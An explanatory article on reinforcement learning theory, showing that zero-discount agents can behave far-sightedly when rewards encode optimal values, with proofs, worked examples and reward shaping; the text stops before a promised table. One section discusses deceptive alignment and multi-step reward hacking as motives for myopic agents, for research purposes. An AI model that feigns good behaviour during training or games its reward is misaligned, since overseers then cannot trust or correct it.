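# Rewards that make far-sighted policies optimal for an agent that maximises only the next reward

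## Discounting, long-run value and the question of short-sighted agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In each situation, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. Because an action can affect which rewards are available later, the designer must decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers usually do this by choosing a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with a discount factor near 1 will give up a small reward now for a larger one later, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward.

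An agent with a discount factor of 0 maximises only its next reward, but it can still act as a far-sighted agent would. The designer also chooses the reward, which can already account for everything that will follow from an action. The discount factor alone therefore doesn't determine how far-sighted the agent's behaviour is.

### Markov decision processes and long-run value

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for that step, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, so the state is a sufficient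 summary of the past.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state (possibly with some randomness). An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

which equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. This recursion is the source of most of what follows.

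According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. With γ = 0.9, the interaction has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step, so it lasts about ten steps on average. With γ = 0, it ends after one step, and all the terms of the sum after r₀ vanish. Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic.

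The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, which may differ from the action under π, and then follows π. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state's value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates these terms with chess. In its example, V^π is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits, Q^π is the value of the position combined with a particular next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the habitual one.

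Any MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that does as well as every other policy from every state at once. Such a policy is optimal. There may be several, but they all share the same values, V*(s) and Q*(s, a). These satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. So V*(s) is simply the largest of the Q*(s, a). When γ is below 1, V* and Q* are the only functions that satisfy the equations. A quantity that began as a sum over an endless future thus has a complete description in terms of single steps.

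To act optimally, an agent only has to pick an action with the highest Q* in each state. It does not need to look ahead, or even to know where its actions lead, because Q* already accounts for the rewards that follow.

The optimal advantage is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). For an ordinary policy, some advantages can be positive because some actions may improve on the policy. Murphy notes that the advantages average to zero when each action is weighted by the policy's probability of taking it. No action improves on an optimal policy, so A* is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Its size is the long-run value lost by taking one wrong action and acting optimally afterwards.

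### A two-state example

A small deterministic problem with a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates this numerically. In state A, the agent has three actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, "idle" gives 0 and leaves the agent in A, and "advance" gives 0 and leads to state B. In B, the agent has two actions. "Collect" gives a reward of 4 and "leave" gives 0, and both end the episode. The agent receives no further reward after the episode ends.

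It is easiest to work backwards. In B the agent can get 4 or 0, so V*(B) = 4. In A, taking is worth 1, and advancing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Idling is worth 0.9 × V*(A), which is less than V*(A) because V*(A) is at least 1, so idling cannot be the best action in A. V*(A) is therefore the larger of 1 and 3.6, which is 3.6, and idling is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | What follows | Q* | A* |
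|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | end | 1 | −2.6 |
| A | idle | 0 | A again | 3.24 | −0.36 |
| A | advance | 0 | B | 3.6 | 0 |
| B | collect | 4 | end | 4 | 0 |
| B | leave | 0 | end | 0 | −4 |

The value for idling is high, even though the action achieves nothing, because Q* measures the return when the agent behaves optimally after the first step. One idle step only postpones the trip to B, which reduces the value of 3.6 by a tenth. An agent that idles at every step collects nothing, and the table does not show the value of that policy. Taking the 1 is a much worse mistake than idling once, because it ends the episode and the agent cannot recover.

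The discount factor here is 0.9 rather than 1 because, without discounting, waiting does not reduce the return. Idling and advancing would then tie at 4, and the action values would never favour moving. Murphy shows the same effect in a corridor of cells with a reward of 1 for entering the goal at one end. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell is indifferent between walking towards the goal and walking away from it, because it can always turn round later. At γ = 0.9, the values fall with distance from the goal and the agent takes the shortest path. At γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has any value, so the agent has no basis for choosing a direction anywhere else in the corridor.

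### The same problem with a discount factor of zero

With γ = 0 and the same rewards, the Bellman equation in the two-state example reduces to V(s) = maxₐ r(s, a). In state A, the agent compares immediate rewards of 1, 0 and 0, takes the 1, and the episode ends. This is the greedy policy, which picks an action with the highest expected immediate reward in each state. Judged at γ = 0.9, its value from A is 1, which is 2.6 less than the optimal 3.6. If the agent had started in B, it would have collected the 4, just as a far-sighted agent does, because the best action in B also has the highest immediate reward.

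Advancing is worth 4γ from A and taking is worth 1, so an agent with any discount factor below 1/4 takes the 1, just as an agent with γ = 0 does. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers agree in calling γ = 0 myopic and asks whether a γ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is myopic too. Denis answers using Blackwell optimality, a standard notion from the theory of MDPs. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold γ* up to 1, and Denis calls a discount factor below that threshold myopic. In the two-state example, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to advance and then collect, and the threshold is 1/4.

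The threshold can be far higher than that. Denis considers an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying is better whenever ε exceeds γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, staying is better for every discount factor below about 0.955. A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore myopic in Denis's sense for the long walk, although it is more than high enough for the two-state example.

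This suggests that a discount factor is "myopic" only relative to a particular set of rewards and transitions. In the two-state example, the designer could give the agent the reward of 3.6 at the moment it advances, and an agent with γ = 0 would then choose to advance. As Murphy remarks, the designer chooses both the discount factor and the reward function, and both have to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

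### Why alignment researchers want short-sighted agents

Most work in reinforcement learning treats short-sightedness as a defect, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, have wanted it on purpose. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero. (The rate here is the factor γ, whereas economists often use "discount rate" in a sense where zero means no discounting at all.) The hope was that such an agent would not be deceptively aligned, meaning that it would not behave well during training merely to pursue some other goal later. Such deception gives up reward now for reward later, and an agent that puts no weight on later rewards seems to have no motive for it. The essay illustrates this with a button that gives a reward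 of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Refraining from pressing it stands in for deception, so the goal is an agent that reliably presses. If γ discounts from one episode to the next, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ more than refraining, so an agent with γ = 0 presses. But a suitable reward reverses this. At γ = 0.9, the long-run value of pressing, compared with refraining, is 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that receives −8 as its immediate reward for pressing and 0 for refraining leaves the button alone, even though its own discount factor is still 0.

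Hubinger and his co-author acknowledged that, in the degenerate case, "there exists a myopic utility function that fits any sequence ...", so knowing that an agent is myopic can never be enough to guarantee safety. They did not expect this to matter much in practice. They worried about the goal "do well at SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network during training), which an agent could pursue myopically and still be unsafe. But they thought this goal was more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and they saw no way for training to reach it through small changes that each improve performance. That is a judgement about what training tends to find, and it does not change the logical point that myopia alone cannot guarantee safety. Other alignment researchers have argued that point much more forcefully.

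The essay also describes ways a zero-discount agent might choose not to press the button without any change to the reward. For instance, it might reason that its predecessors decide exactly as it does, so if it refrains, they will have refrained too and spared it the penalty. Such cases depend on the agent's beliefs and its theory of rational choice, and are a separate difficulty from the one about rewards.

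### Objective, training procedure and way of thinking

Some of the disagreement about myopic agents comes from using one term for several things. A discount factor of zero can describe an objective, a training procedure or, more loosely, the way an agent thinks.

As an objective, short-sightedness means maximising the expected next reward. All the calculations above use the term in this sense, the only one precise enough to prove theorems about. An objective determines which policies are best, but not how an agent comes to have one of them or what happens inside the agent when it acts.

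A training procedure is myopic if it reinforces each action only by the feedback given for that action, so a reward that arrives three steps later does not strengthen the earlier action that made it possible. *MONA* (2025) proposes a procedure of this type to counter multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a strategy spread over many steps that earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. MONA trains the agent on the immediate reward plus an approval term, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. In the two-state example, an overseer who knew the value of B might grant 3.6 for advancing, and the agent would learn to advance even though the later reward of 4 did not reinforce that step. Myopic training can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour, because the foresight is meant to come from the overseer rather than the optimisation.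 An agent trained this way gains nothing from the preparatory steps of an opaque scheme unless the overseer approves of those steps individually.

Hubinger and his co-author cared about a separate question, which is how the trained agent thinks. By myopia they mean myopic cognition, which myopic training might produce but does not guarantee, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly what that is. They also distinguish "reward", the signal the training environment supplies, from "utility", whatever the agent is internally trying to maximise. The two need not match. *Partial Agency*, another essay on alignment, points out that a trained system which itself optimises for something could give myopic responses throughout training while having less myopic values internally.

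The two-state example shows that the discount factor is a poor guide to whether an agent plans. Suppose two agents both have γ = 0 and both receive the Q* column of the table as their reward. The first has memorised the column, and in state A it advances because 3.6 is the largest of three stored numbers. The second has no stored values, so each time it is in A it simulates the move to B, finds the 4 there, multiplies it by 0.9 and compares the result with what it gets from simulating the other two actions. The agents have the same objective and take the same actions, but only the second is planning.

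## Using optimal action values as the reward

In the two-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 advances from A when its rewards are the values in the Q* column of the table. The same substitution works in every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The designer keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities, replaces the reward r(s, a) with Q*(s, a), and sets the discount factor to 0. The new problem then has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one.

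### Why the optimal policies coincide

At a discount factor of 0, the value of a policy in a state is its expected immediate reward there. With Q* as the reward, a policy is therefore optimal if and only if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q*. The remaining step is to show that these policies are also the optimal policies at the original γ.

Suppose first that a policy π takes only actions with the highest Q*. The highest Q* in a state is V* of that state, so the Bellman equation gives

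V*(s) = E[ r₀ + γV*(s₁) ]

where s₁ is the state after one step from s under π. The same equation holds at s₁, at s₂ and so on. Substituting it into itself n times gives

V*(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ ] + γⁿ E[ V*(sₙ) ]

Because V* is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, and the rest converges to the return of π. So π achieves V*(s) from every state s and is optimal.

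Now suppose that in some state s the policy π sometimes takes an action whose Q* is below V*(s). Nothing the agent does after its first step can beat optimal behaviour, so Q^π(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) for every action. Hence

V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a) ≤ Σ π(a | s) Q*(s, a) < V*(s)

and π is not optimal. This completes the proof.

In the two-state example, the zero-discount agent advances and then collects, like the far-sighted agent. The optimal value of each state also stays the same, since the best immediate reward is now 3.6 in A and 4 in B, but the values of non-optimal policies generally change. Subtracting V*(s) from every reward in state s would not change how the actions there compare, so using the optimal advantage A* as the reward would make the same policies optimal.

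The proof fails at γ = 1. Without discounting, idling and advancing both have a Q* of 4 in the example, so a zero-discount agent with those rewards can idle in A at every step. That policy is optimal in the new problem but collects no reward in the original one. The proof requires the last term to shrink to zero, which doesn't happen here because an agent that idles for n steps is still in A, and V*(A) is still 4.

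"Optimal" here also has to mean best from every state. If the designer judges a zero-discount agent only by its expected reward from the starting state, nothing after the first step counts. An agent that starts in A could advance and then leave B empty-handed, and its first reward would still be 3.6. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) address this problem for a training method that lowers the discount factor. They require the learning algorithm to find good actions in all the states the agent visits, not only in those where it starts, and note that standard methods such as Q-learning do this.

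When transitions are random, the designer can give the agent a reward of Q*(s, a) as soon as it acts, which requires averaging over the possible next states. Alternatively, the designer can wait one step to see the next state s′ and then give a reward of r(s, a) + γV*(s′). The two rewards have the same expected value, so they lead to the same optimal policies. A designer who knows V* can compute the second without using the transition probabilities.

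### From scores back to rewards

The substitution also runs in reverse. Take any function M(s, a) that assigns a score to each action in each state. The scores may come from a careful overseer, a crude rule or a random number generator. An agent with a discount factor of 0 and reward M picks the highest-scoring action everywhere. For any γ below 1, there is a reward that makes the same policies optimal at that γ:

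R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. If transitions are random, the second term is an average over next states. The formula is just the Bellman equation for Q* with M in place of Q*, solved for the reward.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a short proof that M is the optimal action value of this reward. The proof uses an operation that takes a function Q(s, a) and returns R(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the largest Q in the next state. Applied to M, it adds back what the formula subtracted and returns M, so M satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R. M is also the only solution. If the largest difference between two functions is d, the operation returns functions that differ by at most γd. Since the operation leaves solutions unchanged, two solutions whose largest difference is d must satisfy d ≤ γd, and because γ is below 1, d must be zero.

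Applying the formula to the Q* column of the two-state example at γ = 0.9 recovers the original rewards:

| State | Action | Score M = Q* | γ × best score in next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | idle | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 | 0 |
| A | advance | 3.6 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0 |
| B | collect | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works for any set of scores, including one chosen with no thought for consequences. Suppose someone scores the actions in A as 0 for taking, 5 for idling and 2 for advancing, and the actions in B as 1 for collecting and 3 for leaving. The formula gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and −0.7 in A and leaves the two scores in B unchanged. A far-sighted agent with these rewards idles forever and collects 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, which equals the score for idling. So the fact that a set of scores equals the long-run values under some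 reward is no evidence that any foresight went into the scores.

Xu uses the formula to show how abruptly optimal behaviour can change. In a problem where two actions tie for best, Xu raises the optimal value of one of them by a small amount ε and then computes the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet only one of the two actions is still optimal. Changing Q* first and computing the reward afterwards is much easier than working out how a changed reward affects Q*, which is usually messy.

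*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses a similar formula to learn from people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. It keeps only a table or network of action values, whereas the usual approach fits a reward function to the preferences and then trains a policy on it. Wherever the preference model uses a reward, the method substitutes Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected action value at the next step. The next action comes from a fixed policy rather than from a maximum, so the relation is linear and can be written in matrix form as r = (I − γP^π)Q, where P^π holds the transition probabilities under the policy π. The matrix I − γP^π is invertible, so rewards and action-value functions correspond one to one. The method then improves the policy and fits the values again. As these steps repeat, the underlying reward stays the same, while the action values change with the policy until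 both reach the optimum.

### Moving between two discount factors

Between them, the two formulas translate problems in either direction. Going from γ to 0 means replacing the reward with Q*, and going from 0 to some other discount factor γ′ means applying the reverse formula at γ′. Doing one after the other takes a problem at γ to a problem at γ′ with the same transitions, the same Q* and therefore the same optimal policies. The combined formula is

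r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′) E[ V*(s′) ]

where V* is the optimal value at the original γ. With γ′ = γ, the reward doesn't change. With γ′ = 0, it becomes Q*. In between, the reward supplies part of the long-run value and the agent's own discount factor supplies the rest.

If the discount factor in the two-state example is halved from 0.9 to 0.45, the formula adds 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to the reward for advancing and 0.45 × 3.6 = 1.62 to the reward for idling. Advancing is then worth 1.8 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.6, as before. The formula also works when the discount factor is raised. At γ′ = 0.99, the agent would care more about the future than the designer intends, so the formula reduces the reward for advancing to 0 − 0.09 × 4 = −0.36. Advancing is still worth −0.36 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.6.

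The training method of Cheng and colleagues uses this formula with a guess h(s) in place of V*(s). They multiply the original discount factor γ by a number λ between 0 and 1 and add (1 − λ)γ times the expected value of h(s′) to the reward. If h equals V*, an optimal policy for the reshaped problem is also optimal for the original one, whatever the value of λ. In that case, setting λ = 0 makes the reward equal to Q* and turns the problem into a "contextual bandit", a standard problem in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action, and only has to learn which action gives the highest immediate reward.

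### Rewards that depend only on the state

All of this assumes that the reward can depend on the action. Many theoretical papers instead use a reward R(s) that the agent receives for being in a state s. At a discount factor of exactly 0, every policy is then optimal, because the agent is already in s and receives R(s) whatever it does next.

One remedy is for the agent to maximise the expected reward of the next state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead defines the zero-discount case as the limit of the set of optimal policies as the discount factor approaches 0 from above. This limit exists because any two ways of moving through the states can swap places in the ranking at only finitely many discount factors. Below the smallest positive one, the set of optimal policies stays the same.

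Under the first definition, the transfer to zero discount works perfectly, with V* as the new state reward. For a state reward, the Bellman equation is

V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ E[ V*(s′) ]

and the action affects only the second term. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, an action is therefore optimal exactly when it leads to the highest expected V* in the next state. An agent that cares only about the next state's reward, and whose reward is V*, has the same optimal policies as the original agent.

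Under the limit definition, every policy that is optimal with the new reward was also optimal with the original reward, but the converse can fail. When the discount factor is very small, the next state matters far more than anything later, so an optimal policy must pick a next state with the highest V*. If two next states tie, later states break the tie, which can rule out a policy that was originally optimal.

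A small example with γ = 1/2 illustrates this. From a start state, going up leads to U1 and then U2, and going down leads to D1 and then D2. Both routes then end. The reward is 1 at U1, 2 at D2, and 0 at the other states.

| State | Original reward | V* at γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | 1 | 1 |
| U2 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 | 0 | 1 |
| D2 | 2 | 2 |

Up and down are equally good, because a reward of 2 that comes one step later is worth 1. Now let V* be the reward and let the new discount factor be a small positive number δ. Ignoring the start state, which contributes the same either way, going up earns δ and going down earns δ + 2δ². Down is strictly better for every positive δ, so only down is optimal in the limit as δ approaches 0. This happens because the value of D2 is counted twice, once in the value of D1, which is 1 only because D2 comes next, and again when the agent reaches D2.

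Exact ties like this one are rare. For any given discount factor, the rewards that produce a tie between actions with different consequences form a set of measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero. For all other rewards, the two definitions give the same optimal policies.

To move a state reward from one positive discount factor γ to another, γ′, Turner and colleagues use the formula

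R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ maxₐ E[ V*(s′) ]

with V* again computed from R at γ. The proof resembles the one for action scores. V* satisfies the Bellman equation for R′ at γ′, the solution is unique, and so V* is the optimal value function of the new problem. Optimal actions in both problems are those with the highest expected V* in the next state, and the two sets of optimal policies are identical, ties included. In the example, R′ gives 1 to U1, 0 to U2, 2 to D2 and 1 − 2γ′ to D1. At γ′ = 0.9 the agent must pay 0.8 to pass through D1, which cancels the extra weight it now gives to the 2 that follows.

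The choice of discount factor therefore does not restrict which sets of policies a designer can make optimal. Suppose a set contains exactly the deterministic policies that are optimal for some state reward at one discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Then for each other discount factor in that range, some state reward makes exactly those deterministic policies optimal. Some state reward also does this for an agent that maximises only the next state's reward. Turner and colleagues use a version of this result in their work on power-seeking. They show that if a pattern of movement through the states is uniquely best for some reward at one discount factor, then for each other discount factor some reward makes it uniquely best.

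The limit definition is again the exception. Suppose the example also has a state W, from which the agent can move to U2 or D2, and the reward must make D2 the only optimal choice from W while keeping up and down tied at the start. R′ achieves this at any particular γ′, but its value for D1 depends on γ′. For a fixed reward to preserve the tie, R(U1) + δR(U2) must equal R(D1) + δR(D2) for every sufficiently small δ. That is possible only if U1 and D1 have equal rewards and U2 and D2 do too, but then the choice at W is also a tie.

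### Behaviour that no state reward can single out

State rewards do restrict behaviour in another way, which doesn't depend on discounting. Suppose the agent can go up or down in each of two states, and that from both states up leads to X and down leads to Y. Consider the policy that goes up from the first state and down from the second. If X and Y differ in value, the only optimal choice from both states is to go to the one worth more. If they are worth the same, every policy is optimal. So no state reward makes this policy the only optimal one at any discount factor.

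A reward that depends on actions avoids this problem. The designer can give a score of 1 to the two desired actions and 0 to the others, which makes the desired actions optimal at a discount factor of 0. The reverse formula then gives a reward that keeps them optimal at any other discount factor below 1.

Even then, some sets of policies cannot be the full set of optimal policies. Whether an action is optimal in a given state does not depend on what the policy does in other states, so mixing the choices of two optimal policies gives another optimal policy. The example above has four deterministic policies, which form fifteen non-empty sets. Rewards on actions can make nine of those sets optimal, one for each way of allowing up, down or both in each state. Going up from both states and going down from both states cannot be the only two optimal policies, because the mixed policies would also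 be optimal. Rewards on states can produce only three of the nine sets: only up from both states, only down from both states, or all four policies.

In general, a set of policies that is optimal for a state reward must reflect consistent preferences over where to go next. One assignment of numbers to states has to fit every choice, including choices between random outcomes, much as one utility function must fit all of a rational agent's choices between lotteries. A policy that picks X over Y in one state, Y over Z in another and Z over X in a third cannot be uniquely optimal, because no three numbers fit those preferences.

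Any short-sighted agent has a far-sighted counterpart if rewards are assigned to actions, but if rewards are assigned to states, only agents whose immediate preferences are consistent in this way have one.

### The cost of finding Q*

Converting scores to rewards takes much less work than converting rewards to Q*, which requires solving the original problem. To find the reward for an action, the designer looks one step ahead, finds the best score in the next state, and subtracts γ times that from the action's own score. This can be awkward when there are too many actions to check, but it involves no long-range planning.

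The standard way to compute Q* when the transition probabilities are known is to start with a guess of zero everywhere and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, with each pass accounting for rewards one step further ahead. In the two-state example, the first pass gives the immediate rewards, and an agent that acted on them would take the reward of 1. The second pass raises advancing to 3.6 and idling to 0.9. The third raises idling to 3.24, and the values stop changing. In larger problems the values may never settle exactly, but each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Cutting the initial error to a hundredth takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, learning them also requires exploring the environment.

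A designer who knows Q* already has an optimal policy, which is to choose the action with the highest value in each state. Training a zero-discount agent with Q* as the reward only reproduces that policy, so using the theorem as a training method is circular. The theorem is best read as a statement about which behaviours are compatible with a zero discount.

An approximate version can still be useful, because an imperfect reward can rank the right action first. After only two passes in the two-state example, the value for idling is still far too low, but advancing already ranks first. Cheng and colleagues take their guess of V* from an expert's knowledge of the task or from records of earlier behaviour. The guess must get the relative values of states right, but adding the same constant everywhere makes no difference. In a ten-cell corridor where moving right is always optimal at γ = 0.9,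 they halved the discount factor and tried two guesses. Using the value function of a short-sighted policy made the agent act suboptimally, while using that of a policy that moves at random produced optimal behaviour. The random policy earns even less reward from the starting cell than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the corridor in the same way as V*.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. With a guess learned from recorded behaviour, a λ of about 0.95 worked best. This lowers the agent's discount factor by only 5%, but it keeps the horizon below twenty steps on average, and the guess replaces the rewards after that. Performance dropped when they raised λ above 0.98, so they attributed the faster learning to both the shorter horizon and the guidance from the guess.

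A human overseer who scores each action as it happens faces the same problem as the designer. To give 3.6 for advancing, the overseer must already know that B contains a reward of 4 and that the agent will collect it. With ordinary rewards and a far-sighted agent, the overseer could give the 4 only when the agent earned it, and the agent would learn for itself that advancing was worthwhile. Critics of myopic training consider this extra burden a serious handicap.

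## Shaping the reward with the optimal value function

Reward shaping, which is more common than replacing the reward with Q*, keeps the original reward and adds a bonus that guides the agent while it learns. For instance, the bonus might reward the agent for moving towards a goal that it would otherwise take a long time to find.

A careless bonus can change which policies are optimal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. To see why, suppose that there is no discounting, that every step gives a reward of −1 and that a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back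 then give a total reward of 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth forever. A penalty of 3 for the step back removes this gain.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

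F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Whatever the potential, the shaped problem has the same optimal policies at the discount factor γ as the original problem.

The proof is a short sum. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum, in which each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

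The same cancellation works after any first action, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q^π(s, a) and V^π(s) for every policy π. Advantages are differences between the two, so they don't change. A policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in the shaped problem as in the original, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had already established a similar result in control theory in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy.

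### The sense in which the potential form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which adding the bonus makes the agent's behaviour suboptimal. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use a potential to guarantee that the bonus won't do this.

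Other bonuses can still preserve the optimal policy in some problems. Suppose the designer of the two-state example lowers the reward for leaving B from 0 to −1 and changes nothing else. This change isn't potential-based, because collecting and leaving both lead from B to the end of the episode, and a potential would have to give them the same bonus. The optimal policy is still to advance and collect. But if the reward for leaving had originally been 4.5, the same change would have reduced it to 3.5 and made collecting the better action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which is larger than the set of potential-based ones.

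The original converse assumes that any state might lead to any other, but designers usually know more than that. In a grid, for example, they may know that the agent can only move to a neighbouring cell, even if they don't know where the walls are. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that potential-based shaping is usually still the only addition that is safe for every reward and every environment consistent with what the designer knows. The result requires only that, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the environment might let the agent choose between them through its action.

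### The optimal value function as the potential

Since any potential is allowed, the designer can choose V*. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

which is the optimal advantage. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, V*(A) = 3.6, V*(B) = 4 and a potential of 0 once the episode has ended, the calculation is:

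| State | Action | Original reward | + 0.9 × V* of next state | − V* of current state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | 0 | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| A | idle | 0 | 3.24 | −3.6 | −0.36 |
| A | advance | 0 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |
| B | collect | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| B | leave | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

When transitions are random, the shaped reward equals A* only on average. Suppose the best action in a state gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or to the end of the episode. At γ = 0.9, the current state has value 4.5, so the shaped reward is either 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 or 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. The average is 0, as it should be for an optimal action, but the individual rewards partly reflect luck.

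With V* as the potential, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0. An optimal agent never earns anything, and any other agent loses something. This makes the discount factor irrelevant, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, prove in a more general form. Their theorem covers any reward whose highest value in every state is 0. No policy can have a positive return under such a reward, and the greedy policy earns 0 at every step, so the optimal value of every state is 0. The Bellman equation becomes

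Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a)

and the discount factor multiplies nothing. In each state, the optimal actions are exactly those with a reward of 0. An agent that receives A* will therefore advance and collect at a discount factor of 0, 0.9 or even 1. Q* as a reward lacks this property. At 0.9, an agent with those rewards would rather idle forever, for 3.24 a step, than let the episode end.

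The discount factor here is the agent's own. The designer's discount factor still matters, because the designer used it to compute V*. If the designer had used γ = 0.2, advancing would have been worth only 0.8, and taking the 1 would have been the best action in A. The rewards in A would have been 0 for taking, −0.8 for idling and −0.2 for advancing, and an agent that received them would take the 1 at every discount factor. An agent that maximises A* therefore follows the designer's trade-off between present and future, whatever its own discount factor.

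If the designer doesn't discount (γ = 1), the exception from the previous section returns, and an agent that maximises A* may idle in A forever. Klassen's slides exclude such cases by assuming that, without discounting, every policy eventually reaches an absorbing end state, which a policy that idles in A forever never does.

### Shaping at one discount factor and solving at another

The shaping theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus preserves the optimal policies when the bonus and the agent's objective use the same discount factor. A designer who builds future value into the reward for a short-sighted agent computes the bonus at γ, but the agent's discount factor is 0, so the guarantee does not apply.

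Shaping cannot preserve this agent's optimal policy, because the agent has to abandon the greedy policy for the original reward. If the designer shaped the reward at the agent's own discount factor of 0, the bonus would be 0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, and the agent in A would still take the reward of 1. The bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes this agent's behaviour only because the two discount factors differ. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) and *Length Value Model* (2026), which both discuss shaping for language models or similar networks, list matching discount factors among the conditions for preserving the optimal policies.

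An agent with a discount factor of 0 picks the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)]

since subtracting Φ(s) doesn't affect the comparison. This is one-step lookahead, which treats the potential as the value of the next state. It produces an optimal policy for the original problem if the actions it ranks highest are optimal in every state, and V* guarantees that. Other potentials may or may not work. The table shows the results in state A of the two-state example, with the bonus computed at γ = 0.9.

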